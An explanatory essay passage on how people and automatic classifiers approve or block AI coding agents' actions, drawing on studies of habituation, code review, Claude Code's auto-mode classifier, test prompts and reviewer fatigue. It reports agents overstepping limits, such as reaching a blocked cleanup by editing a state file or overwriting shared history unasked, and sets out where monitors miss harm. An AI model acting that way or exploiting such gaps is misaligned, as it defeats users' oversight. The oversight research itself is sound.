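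People who know the dangers or work where the stakes are high should have more to gain from reading prompts. But a developer of medical software doesn't personally bear the harm to a patient, so the neglect could arise because the loss falls on someone else. Habituation could also explain it, since Wu and colleagues did not measure how many prompts each developer had answered.

These findings are all self-reported. Respondents may not notice how little they read, and few like to admit it. The strict screening that cut 583 submissions to 203 may also have removed some honest answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they didn't ask about allow-rules. The 64% measures reported habits and can't be converted into a miss rate.

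### Checking the work and still missing the fault

People who inspect an agent's work can still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, contained a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. Automatic checks ran on each solution and passed the code with the silent defect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

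In one billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Ordinary carelessness explains little of this, since they went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, and most failures to fix a defect came after that step.

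| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two further defects were fixed without following this path. In 23 of the tasks that programmers failed or nearly failed to check properly, they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced output that showed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

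Programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect survived, so confidence was no guide to success. Time was a better guide, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The share of defects fixed also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers.

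The main problem was low sensitivity, because most of the programmers' checks couldn't have exposed the defect or they misread the result. None of the four explanations accounts for most of these misses. Two of every three tasks had a fault, so rarity can't have pushed the criterion up. A vigilance decrement or habituation would have made the second round worse, but the share fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Between the rounds, the programmers had seen how their first three solutions performed and had more practice. Some said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, which is a form of rational neglect.

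Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes programmers check more closely, and that a single success is enough to end this. A person who updates their estimate of the base rate too quickly would behave the same way.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from six people, and the share of programmers who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but called it suggestive. The 9% is also lower than it should be if the effect of a failure simply wore off. Detection would then have returned to its usual level, which was about 39% for silent defects that came before any visible failure in the round. At that rate,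 one success or none in 11 attempts would happen only about 3.5% of the time if the attempts were independent. A success may make people more complacent than they were at the start, but it is at least as likely that this small group was unlucky or less skilled.

### Approval habits over months

Laboratory sessions of an hour or two are too short to show the habits that agents' users build over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of each reviewer's history, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments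 on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who were only learning to trust better code would approve more often but inspect it as carefully as before, and the fall in comments suggests that reviewers inspected it less. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to object to, so if the agents' code had fewer faults, equally careful reviewers would also comment less and approve more often.

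Yu and colleagues checked whether the agents' code had improved, but their tests can't rule it out. Submissions stayed about the same size, but they could still have contained fewer mistakes. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell while approvals of agents' code rose, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. That pattern also fits agents that were getting better, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. A statistical model attributed the rise to each reviewer's experience instead of the date. However, each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the model has little information for separating the two effects.

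The median delay before a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers may have had a growing backlog, or they may have put agents' submissions at the end of the queue. The delay doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

A vigilance decrement is the least plausible of the four explanations, because it develops within a single watch and the reviewers had ordinary rest over a period of months. Rational neglect, a stricter criterion for objecting and habituation all remain possible. Deciding among them would require a measure of how many faults the approved code contained, which Yu and colleagues did not have.

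Experienced users may also change how they supervise instead of supervising less. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users in Anthropic's February study relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Someone who does this may still stop some harmful actions, even if they click through every prompt. But following a moving stream of text is the kind of monitoring task in which vigilance does decline.

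### From reviewing code to approving actions

Results from code review are hard to apply to action approvals. A reviewer can spend several minutes on a piece of code, run it, return to it the next day, and often reverse a mistaken approval. A command takes effect as soon as the user approves it. Faults in agents' code are also common, whereas harmful actions are rare. Reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved at most about 42% of the time, compared with the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve. The 39% of silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed is therefore not an estimate of how often users would refuse harmful commands.

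The weak link between confidence and accuracy probably carries over to agent approvals. The programmers stayed confident even after seeing some of their earlier solutions fail, and users of approval prompts get less feedback. People can also check an action without checking the right thing, and this should carry over too, since rereading `cargo build` would not reveal a tampered package. Evidence from both settings supports the finding that approvals rise with experience, since the testers refused less often as they saw more prompts and a third of practitioners say they have become less careful. The cause of the rise in code review is too uncertain to generalize to other settings.

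Careful code review does not seem to carry over to approval prompts, so a team that reviews its agents' code thoroughly can't assume that its members read the prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a list gives people something concrete to check, which an approval prompt seldom does.

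## What lowers the miss rate

An approval system stops a harmful action only if the permission rule triggers a prompt, the person reads it, and the person then refuses. Let *h* be the rule's hit rate, *r* the share of prompts the person reads and *H* the hit rate of someone who reads. If the person picks which prompts to read without regard to risk, the share of harmful actions stopped is

*h* × *r* × *H*.

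The factors multiply, so a big improvement in one has little effect while another is close to zero. Suppose again that 15% of Anthropic's testers read the dangerous prompt and 90% of those refused it. If every tester who read the prompt had refused it, the share stopped would have risen from 13.5% to 15%, whereas if all testers had read it and refused at the same 90% rate, the share would have risen to 90%.

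### Fewer prompts

In the running example, the broad rule prompts on every harmful action, but reading its 1,000 prompts takes more time than it saves by preventing harm, so a sensible user reads none of them. The narrower rule prompts on 90% of harmful actions. It cuts the prompts to about 100 and raises the base rate to 1 in 112, above the 1 in 175 at which reading becomes worthwhile. A reader with a d′ of 2 now does best with a criterion of 1.05, refusing 83% of the harmful prompts and 15% of the harmless ones. Since a tenth of harmful actions run without a prompt, the reader stops 0.9 × 0.83, or 75%, of all harmful actions.

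The table gives the average losses in minutes over 10,000 actions.

| Policy | Harmful actions stopped | Reading | False alarms | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule, approve everything unread | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Broad rule, read everything | 44% | 333 | 16 | 56 | 405 |
| Narrower rule, read everything | 75% | 34 | 15 | 25 | 74 |
| Narrower rule, refuse everything unread | 90% | 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |

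Someone who reads the narrower rule's 100 prompts stops more harm than someone who reads all 1,000 from the broad rule, because a higher base rate of harm justifies refusing on weaker evidence. Refusing everything the narrower rule flags would stop even more harm, but it would also block 100 harmless actions. The reader approves about 85 of those, but also approves some harmful actions that refusing everything would have stopped.

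The calculation optimistically assumes that d′ stays at 2. A filter removes the requests that are easy to recognise as harmless, so the remaining harmless requests look more like the harmful ones. If the reader's d′ on the remaining requests is 1, the share of harmful actions stopped falls to 59%. Reading a request then saves 19 seconds on average but takes 20, so the reader again does better to approve without reading.

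### An automatic filter's error rates

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a much narrower filter than any rule about types of command, and it blocks actions without asking the user. A quick first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something.

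In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach allowed | Data theft allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly ten more harmful actions in every hundred. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, about 1 in 900 of the actions the first stage alone would block is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the two stages together would block an average of 40 harmless actions and 0.83 harmful ones, so about 1 in 49 blocked actions would be harmful.

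The share of blocks that are correct changes fairly little with the miss rate, the least certain number in the table. The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but over that range the share only moves between 1 in 45 and 1 in 58. It depends far more on how often agents attempt harm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about one block in six is correct. If one in 100,000 is harmful, about one block in 480 is correct.

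About 1 in 49 blocks is correct, which is well above the reading threshold, so a person could usefully review them. A reader with a d′ of 2 would confirm 91% of the correct blocks, so review would stop 0.83 × 0.91, or 76%, of harmful actions overall, compared with 83% if all the blocks stand. With the running example's other numbers, letting the blocks stand is the better policy whenever a false alarm wastes less than about 40 seconds. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as a single retry.

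### Harm the filter passes

Human reviewers don't catch the harmful actions that the classifier misses, because they have no reason to read the actions it allows. In the example, it allows 9,959 actions, of which an average of 0.17 are harmful, or about 1 in 59,000. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

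Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not, and judged 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the harmful ones. Of all the actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows file edits inside the project without review. For instance, when the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing the file that records a system's state.

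Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary work, so the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocked both kinds about equally often, which gives a d′ of roughly zero. Anthropic's own tests give a d′ of about 3.6, though that figure combines two different sets of actions. The user has an advantage over any filter in these ambiguous cases, because the user knows what they meant.

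Auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. If false alarms were random and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. A run of blocks therefore usually has a cause, such as an agent that keeps pursuing something the user never authorised, or a company storage system that the classifier treats as external because nobody has listed it as trusted. The user can tell these apart, and such a prompt deserves much more attention than an average one.

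Some hard cases aren't worth passing to a person. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's data came from and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. They suggest sending the unknowns to a person. In their tests, the monitor answered "unknown" for 6 of 120 harmful requests and 2 of 120 harmless ones. At those rates, the running example's 1,000 prompts would produce about 17 unknowns with a base rate of roughly 1 in 330, which is too low to justify 20 seconds of reading each. The monitor's "violation" verdicts would have a base rate of about 1 in 48. The test counts are small, but the calculation shows that a filter's uncertainty is a poor guide to where a person is useful if the filter is also often uncertain about harmless requests.

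For the most serious harms, designers can take the decision away from both reviewers. Anthropic's classifier, for example, is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Test prompts

A reviewer's criterion depends on how common harmful requests seem. Designers can make them seem more common without changing the actual rate, for example by inserting test prompts, which are harmful-looking requests that the system never carries out.

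For years, airports have used threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate on these images falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at one European airport. In the same study, 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, and about a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for images of bags and 65% for images of loose items in trays. Screeners may catch some images because they look fake, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons they would find.

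Laboratory experiments suggest that the lower miss rate for frequent targets carries over to the search for rare ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with simulated baggage. People searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which held a weapon, and got no feedback. Scattered among these were ten bursts of 40 bags in which half held a weapon and people did get feedback. People missed weapons no more often when they were rare than during the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered the criterion. Two later studies, of professional baggage screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer, found that bursts also raised d′.

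The effect of a burst of extra targets fades within a few dozen searches, so Chen and Howe tried adding them continuously. Their participants looked for a faint letter T that appeared in 4% of images, and adding images that always contained a T raised the share to 44%. Participants knew why the extra images were there but still became readier to report a target, which suggests that employers could get this effect without deceiving their staff. But d′ was not clearly better than under the system used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. A second experiment with tumour-like blobs had the same result, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each condition had only 13 or 14 people as first readers, so they could have missed a modest gain.

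In the largest test, Epping and colleagues had 290 people label images of blood cells for prize money in contests on a working platform. Two thirds of the images were unlabelled, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers, and people got feedback on them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these images for some people and in 50% for others. Feedback on the 50% set lowered the miss rate on the unlabelled images but raised the false alarm rate, whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability.

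Balanced feedback raised the overall share of cancerous cells that labellers saw only from 20% to 30%, so the feedback itself probably caused much of the drop in misses. Contest rankings depended entirely on the images with known answers, so labellers whose scored images were half cancerous had good reason to say "cancer" more often, and they may have been adapting to the test. Reviewers who are graded on test prompts may likewise adopt the criterion that suits the tests.

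In Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for a rare T among Ls. Mixing in 50 test displays that always contained a T raised their hit rate on the other displays without increasing false alarms. When students looked for both a T and an O but the test displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew people's gaze towards items that resembled the tested target, but people examined no more items than before. Similarly, in the 2007 baggage study, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

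A set of test prompts that all delete folders may train a reviewer to notice deletions without helping them notice a leaked password. Test prompts would need to cover many kinds of harm, including subtle ones, and look like the agent's real requests. A good score on deletions is also weak evidence that a reviewer will catch other harms. Even for one kind of harm, a reviewer who catches six test prompts out of ten could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

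In the running example, nine test prompts among the 1,000 would raise the apparent base rate to about 1%. If the reviewer reads everything and adopts the best criterion for that rate, the miss rate for real harm falls from 56% to 16%, and the number of false alarms rises from 16 to 160. The reviewer spends an extra 144 minutes on false alarms to prevent an average of 40 minutes of harm. The test prompts become worthwhile when a miss causes more than about six hours of harm, or when the reviewer's criterion was already too strict, as it seems to be for many people who approve agents' requests.

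Test prompts may affect *r* more than they affect the criterion. If missing a test loses the reviewer as much time as a real miss does, say 100 minutes of retraining, then nine tests per 1,000 prompts make reading worthwhile, because it saves the reviewer 41 seconds per prompt and takes 20. The employer, though, pays for five and a half hours of reading to prevent less than an hour and a half of harm. Combining the tests with a filter is much cheaper, because only about 100 prompts remain to be read.

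Misleading feedback can also loosen the criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found more of the rare targets after researchers told them that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses. An agent that did this would be lying to its user about its own safety record.

### A second reviewer

Adding reviewers helps or hurts depending on how the system combines their answers. Suppose three people judge each request independently, each with a miss rate *m*, and the majority decides. The group misses a harmful request if all three miss it, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

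group miss rate = *m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*).

The miss rate under a majority vote is lower than the individual miss rate *m* when *m* is below 50% and higher when *m* is above it. If most people would approve a harmful request, a larger group is more likely to approve it.

Epping and colleagues analysed data from students who classified blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. Groups of three, five and seven missed more, and the miss rate rose with group size. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed a smaller share and larger groups did better.

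The alternative is to let any one reviewer block the action. A harmful request then gets through only if all the reviewers approve it, which has probability *m*³ for three reviewers. The table compares the rules for three individual miss rates: 40%, the ideal reader's 56% at a base rate of 0.1%, and the 86% of Anthropic's testers. The last row starts from the ideal reader's false alarm rate.

| | One reviewer | Majority of three | Any one of three can block |
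|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 35% | 6% |
| Miss rate | 56% | 59% | 18% |
| Miss rate | 86% | 95% | 64% |
| False alarm rate | 1.6% | 0.07% | 4.6% |

Under the any-one rule, three readers catch 82% of harmful requests and refuse 4.6% of harmless ones. A single reader with a d′ of 2 would have to refuse about 14% of harmless requests to catch as many harmful ones. Besides loosening the criterion, the rule adds evidence, because three people supply more than one. Three people reading 1,000 prompts need almost 17 hours, so the rule suits a handful of dangerous requests, such as changes to a live database.

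The table also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which they rarely are. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 baggage study, when one searcher missed a weapon, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues note that experiments have given conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the prevalence effect. If 30% of harmful requests show no sign of danger in the prompt, every reader will miss those, and three readers who each miss 56% overall would together miss 34% under the any-one rule, almost twice the figure in the table. Pairing a person with a classifier should avoid some shared mistakes, but in Anthropic's study, blocking every command that either one refused would have stopped only 6 more commands than the classifier did alone.

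Votes also discard information. Some of Epping and colleagues' labellers gave probabilities. The researchers corrected these using each person's record on images with known answers, averaged nine for each image, and counted an average above 50% as "cancer". This missed about 55% of the cancerous cells because the averages were too low. Among images with an average of roughly 30% to 40%, about three quarters were cancerous. Correcting the averages in the same way cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms near 3%. The group could already tell the cells apart, but its criterion was in the wrong place. An organisation could adjust reviewers' suspicion ratings in the same way, but only if it had enough test prompts with known answers to work out the correction.

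### Showing consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when the approval prompt shows more information. They compared the ordinary prompt with three others. The first added the exact details of the command. The second also quoted the user's original instructions and included a log of everything the agent had done so far, in time order. The third, a consequence summary, contained the same facts as that log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do. For a request to send an invoice file to an auditor, the summary described how the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now transfer it. The user's instruction to send only totals appeared beside this description. The summary did not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the two.

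Twenty volunteers used each version. The d′ column follows from the two error rates.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| With consequence summary | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

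The miss rate more than halved, and sensitivity rose at every step. People also became more willing to refuse. If d′ had stayed at its level for the ordinary prompt, the same shift in criterion would have lowered the miss rate only to about 43%. Better discrimination accounts for the remaining drop of about 18 points.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The evidence that summarising them helped further is weaker. After adjustment, people using the summary approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people using the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The summary took less time to read than the log. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log.

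The refusals of harmless requests matter more when harm is rare than when half the requests are unsafe. At the filtered base rate of 1 in 112, replacing the ordinary prompt with the consequence summary would add 17 seconds of reading and 3.5 seconds from extra false alarms to each prompt. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, this would be worthwhile once the time lost to a miss exceeded about two hours. The ordinary prompt does slightly better at the running example's loss of 100 minutes per miss, but at 1,000 minutes the summary saves over two minutes more per prompt. A sensible design would therefore keep the short prompt for routine requests and show the summary where the damage could be large or hard to undo.

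The summary's quality depends on the monitor that writes it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the agent's actual commands and lists the sources behind every file, so a report built from private rows is still traced to them after the agent renames it. It detected 107 of 120 violations. Removing the record of sources cut its detection of violations that depended on earlier steps from 86% to 60%. When it used generic warnings about sensitive actions instead of the user's own instructions, it found 37.5% and raised three times as many false alerts.

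A wrong summary could be worse than none, because a reviewer who trusts it has no reason to look further. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong. A monitor that tracks the session's history would also miss a tampered package in a `cargo build`, because the danger is in a script that has not yet run. The reviewer would need to see what the script does.

More evidence helps automatic reviewers too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode's classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic responded mostly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a project contains unsaved work. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed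 about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks are harsher.

### Limiting the load

Each prompt sent to a person may also make the next one less effective. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 agent actions, mostly chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. A language model gives each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold goes to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous one falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%.

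| Requests before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds. Sending less than the best share lets too much through without review, while sending more tires the reviewer. Extra requests reduce safety mainly when they are harmless. Under Turan's formula, a tired reviewer still catches one dangerous request in five, so sending one more dangerous request is always a net gain. But a harmless request at the start of a long queue makes the reviewer more tired for every later request, which can reduce the expected number of catches by up to 0.8. Sending fewer requests is therefore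 safer only if the filter can identify the harmless ones.

No people took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to anyone's behaviour, so the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire this way. Apart from Turan, only a language model judged the actions, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The three agreed only moderately about what was risky, and the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 prompts in the running example. The simulated reviewer also never rests.

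Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, which fits a falling curve. But they started at about 17%, far below Turan's 100%, and a person who hardly reads at the start has little attention to lose. For someone who does read, the formula predicts a larger benefit from a filter than the earlier arithmetic does. With *C* at 50 and no rest, a reviewer facing the running example's 1,000 prompts would catch a harmful one about 26% of the time. With 100 prompts from the narrower rule, the share of harmful actions stopped would be about 68%. A filter that sends fewer harmless requests to a person also makes it harder for an attacker to wear that person down.

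### Designing agents around the reviewer

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that no single fix to the prompt will be enough, because supervising an agent erodes the abilities that supervision needs. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work, yet the operator must still handle the rare cases that are too hard for the machine. Someone who stops writing shell commands will gradually get worse at spotting errors in them. In signal detection terms, the operator loses sensitivity that rest does not restore, and *H* falls over the years.

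Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to treat the reviewer's attention as a design constraint as important as what the agent can do. They suggest that companies that build agents could limit what needs approval, automate checks that require no judgment, group related actions into one review, and ask for more thought at dangerous moments, for example by having the user state what the approval assumes. Organisations that use agents could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people do some of the work without AI, and stop rewarding output in ways that punish careful review. They could also plant known errors, as airports do, and give reviewers who miss one a break or retraining.

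The paper argues for several proposals but doesn't test them as a package. Some look stronger than others in light of the evidence on rare targets. Forcing people to slow down has a poor record; Becker and colleagues list an enforced delay among the measures that failed to remove the prevalence effect. A question that adds ten seconds to every prompt also raises the reading threshold, which gives people more reason to answer it without thinking. Asking it only on the few requests that can do lasting damage adds almost no time overall. Grouping actions saves reading time for file edits, which the user can inspect together and undo, but a command that deletes a shared branch can be reviewed with the batch only if the agent waits to run it.

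If the person who approves a request also benefits from finishing quickly, and someone else suffers when it goes wrong, approving unread may remain the sensible choice for that person however clear the prompt is. Separating the two roles, as proposed, changes that choice, but it requires a second salary, and the reviewer knows less about what the user wanted.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people's habits can. The reply is reasonable, but some adaptation is useful, as when a user learns to skip test runs and read deletions. They also concede that early evidence supports another objection, that users may dislike the remedies.

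Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that weak review could make the agents worse. Developers train models partly on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they finish or how seldom users object. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals would favour requests that are easy to approve without checking, and approval prompts would contain less evidence of harm. The three authors present this as a risk and do not report that it has happened. It could arise unintentionally, since an approval looks the same in the training data whether or not the person read the request.
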